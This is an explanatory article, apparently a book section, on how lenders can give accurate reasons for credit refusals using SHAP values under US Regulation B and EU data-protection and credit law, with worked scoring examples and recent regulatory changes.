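None of these participants had been refused anything. US law already entitles people who are refused credit to some explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through a rule called Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must use the adverse action notice either to state its specific reasons or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. The lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

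Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to explain why they refuse credit. One was to help rejected consumers, who, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, would benefit from knowing, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or were already over-extended. The other, as Shanklin and colleagues explain, was to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. An inaccurate reason serves neither purpose, because it leads the applicant to fix the wrong thing and lets a lender hide the real reason for a refusal behind an innocent one.

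The official interpretation of the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to be faithful, even if they don't seem plausible. They must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender would break the rule if it cited a short credit history because that sounded reasonable, when its model doesn't use credit history length.

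Several other parts of the interpretation affect what a lender can do with SHAP values:

- For a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. This is a strong argument against conditional SHAP, which gave 10 points to the short history in the loan example although the model doesn't use it.
- The notice may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
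- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, and so the notice needs no numbers.
- If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review. A SHAP list for the score would explain the wrong step.
- Listing the factors that lowered a bought-in credit score, which another law requires, does not satisfy this one.

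When an application has gaps but the lender has enough information to decide, the lender can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for rejecting it. If the lender's explanation software fails on such applications, the lender has to find the reasons some other way.

### Scorecards and SHAP values

Lenders may choose their own method for selecting reasons, but the interpretation gives two examples. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. Any method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

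For an additive scorecard, the second example is the same calculation as marginal SHAP. The additive lender's score is 10 + 35A + 25B. When half of all applicants have each mark, the refused applicant's SHAP values are 17.5 for the missed payment and 12.5 for the debt, which are also the amounts by which the applicant's points for each factor exceed the average. The notice would list the missed payment before the debt.

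The result is different in the first example, where the approved applicants closest to the cut-off of 40 have high debt but no missed payment, and score 35. Compared with them, the refused applicant is 35 points worse on payments and no worse on debt, so the notice would give the missed payment as the only reason. This notice is more useful because removing the missed payment would be enough for approval at this lender, but clearing the debt would not.

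Neither example works as written for the original lender, because both need a separate score for each factor and 30 of this lender's points depend on two factors at once. Somebody has to decide how to divide those points between the two factors before comparing either factor's score with an average.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models of this kind, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the procedure's choices the law supports. They considered only refusals that the model and its cut-off produce without human intervention.

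In this procedure, the lender first groups related features into factors it can describe to an applicant. For example, several measures of credit history may become one factor. The lender then chooses an approved reference profile and computes baseline Shapley values, which are SHAP values relative to that profile. All the features in a factor change together. The calculation uses the log-odds of default, where a higher value means a worse application. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

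Grouping features can change which reason ranks first. Suppose five measures of credit history get 6 points each and debt gets 20. Debt ranks first if the measures stay separate, but credit history ranks first with 30 if the lender combines them. A broad group can also make a reason too vague. At the original lender, combining the missed payment with the short history avoids some of the problems with correlated features, but an applicant whose notice says "credit history" might wait for a longer record. The lender could compute the values for the group and name the missed payment in the notice, since it is the only member of the group that the model scores.

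The choice of reference matters at least as much. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the point on the decision boundary closest to the applicant, but their example uses a favourable profile, with every input at the 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. The first example in the official interpretation uses the same comparison. It also suits the educational purpose, because applicants need to know where they fell short of the standard rather than how they differ from an ideal customer.

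This argument is persuasive, but an explanation that uses a single reference near the cut-off can leave out a reason. Among the original lender's approved applicants, those with a missed payment and little debt are closest to the cut-off, with a score of 30. If one of them is the reference, the explanation assigns all 40 points to the debt and none to the missed payment. A notice based on this comparison correctly implies that clearing the debt would be enough. But it omits the missed payment, even though the lender would have approved the loan without it, and a regulator could well regard that as omitting a principal reason.

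Using several references reduces the problem. The next-closest approved applicants have high debt and no missed payment. Compared with them, the missed payment gets an attribution of 50 and the debt gets 0. Averaging the two comparisons gives 25 for the missed payment and 20 for the debt, so both appear in the notice. The first example in the interpretation also averages over applicants near the passing score, but it averages their scores rather than the attributions.

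### Which factors to name

Even with a good reference, it is not obvious that the factors with the largest Shapley values are the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show what the procedure treats as a good notice by rewriting it as a test. Take a notice $N$ that names $k$ factors, and reset a random group of factors $D$ to their reference values. The notice's score is the correlation

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr),$$

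where $s$ is the model's output and $x_{\setminus D}$ is the application after the reset. The first quantity is how far the output falls, and the second is the share of the named factors that were in the group. The groups are drawn with the same weights as in Kernel SHAP. A notice does well if resetting more of its factors tends to go with a larger fall.

For the loan model, the reference is a clean record, and each of the three inputs is a separate factor. These factors form six groups of one or two, all weighted equally. For example, resetting the missed payment alone lowers the score by 50, and resetting both the missed payment and the debt lowers it by 60.

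| Factor named | SHAP value | Average fall, groups with the factor | Average fall, groups without it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 35 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 0.70 |
| High debt | 25 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 0.35 |
| Short history | 0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −0.52 |

The test detects a notice that names only the short history. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the average Shapley value of the factors they name. A lender that chose factors by their Shapley values and then checked its notices with this test would therefore be comparing the procedure with itself. The perfect result would not show whether a large Shapley value is what makes a reason a principal one.

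An example from the same paper shows why someone might doubt that it is. A model adds 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default if they have both a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of their credit limit), but nothing if they have only one of these. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall if only this factor is corrected |
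|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the two omitted factors would help the applicant more. If approval required a fall of 3.5, only the omitted factors would each be enough alone. And if the utilisation figure were wrong in the applicant's file, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

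Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately does not always work. At the lender with the score 10 + 60·max(A, B), this method assigns no effect to either mark, even though together they are the whole reason for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law supports a reference near the approval standard but does not settle how to treat interactions. Dividing joint effects avoids counting them twice, while the educational purpose favours pointing applicants to the changes that matter most. Anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why avoiding double counting should take priority.

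Lenders can often avoid this conflict. The example has only four factors, which is within the number that the CFPB considers helpful, so a lender could name them all. With more factors, it could start with those that have the largest Shapley values, then rerun the model with each remaining factor corrected. The notice should also include any factor whose correction alone would have led to approval. This takes one extra run per remaining factor and finds those that would have changed the decision despite their low Shapley ranking.

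There is no settled test for whether the reasons in a notice to a rejected applicant are good enough. FinRegLab, a research organisation, has tested tools that generate these notices, but Shanklin and colleagues note that it assessed the reasons by different criteria from theirs. When a vendor claims that its tool "passed testing", readers therefore need to know which test was used and with which reference, just as they would for a claim about coverage.

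### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on lenders' use of complex models, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The first, from 2022, had clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. The second had said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons don't specifically and accurately match the real ones. The circulars were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

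Regulation B and its official interpretation still require lenders to give specific, principal and accurate reasons. This duty did not depend on the circulars, so their withdrawal does not allow a lender to simply pick the closest reason on a sample form.

The larger change was CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April. It rejects liability for disparate impact (policies that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects on protected groups), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues confirm that it leaves the notification requirements in place, and CFPB's overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's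 topics.

The rule also leaves in place the ban on disparate treatment, which is treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues think notices mainly discourage this kind of discrimination, so the case for accurate reasons is as strong as before. However, there will be less data for checking those reasons, because a second rule, of 1 May, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

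Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. Fair-housing groups and two analytics companies filed the first in Washington on 27 May. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Lenders have to follow the amended regulation unless a court sets it aside, and they would have to give reasons either way.

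### Full delivery coverage in the US

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications and stores a SHAP list for every one, so that its delivery coverage for refusals is 100%. This proves very little about compliance. If the letters say only that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score, all 1,000 are insufficient, even with the SHAP lists on file. If the letters give reasons taken from the short-history explainer, all 1,000 are inaccurate. And if employees refused 100 of the applications after the model had approved them, the lists for those 100 do not explain the refusals, because the model did not make those decisions.

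The lender can also comply fully without explaining 100% of its refusals. If it sends 1,000 notices that mention the right to ask for reasons and 50 applicants ask, it needs 50 accurate statements within 30 days, which cover 5% of its refusals. A more informative report would give the share of refused applicants who received a valid notice on time and the results of checking a sample of the stated reasons against the model.

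### Explanations under EU law

EU law places more weight on how a decision came about than on a list of reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice decided what this means for credit assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found them not creditworthy enough.

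The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

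That suggestion comes close to what the loan applicant wants to know. SHAP values don't give the answer, but the lender can get it by rerunning the model: "With low debt, your score would have been 30 and we would have approved the loan." A lender that already computes SHAP values has everything it needs to write this sentence. It should make clear that the sentence describes the assessment it made, not a promise about a future application.

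A lender cannot automatically withhold an explanation on the grounds of trade secrecy. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the lender's interests against the applicant's. A sentence about the effect of lower debt has the further advantage of revealing little about the rest of the model.

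The EU's new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. The AI Act, which classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, also provides a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. That right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it may add little for consumer loans.

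A lender with 100% delivery coverage could still fall short of each of these rules. Under the data protection rules, a stored SHAP list does not describe the procedure, and most applicants would not understand it. Under the directive, the lender also needs an employee who can explain the assessment, listen to an objection and change the outcome. If the applicant replies that the missed payment belongs to someone else, that employee must be able to correct the entry and rerun the model.
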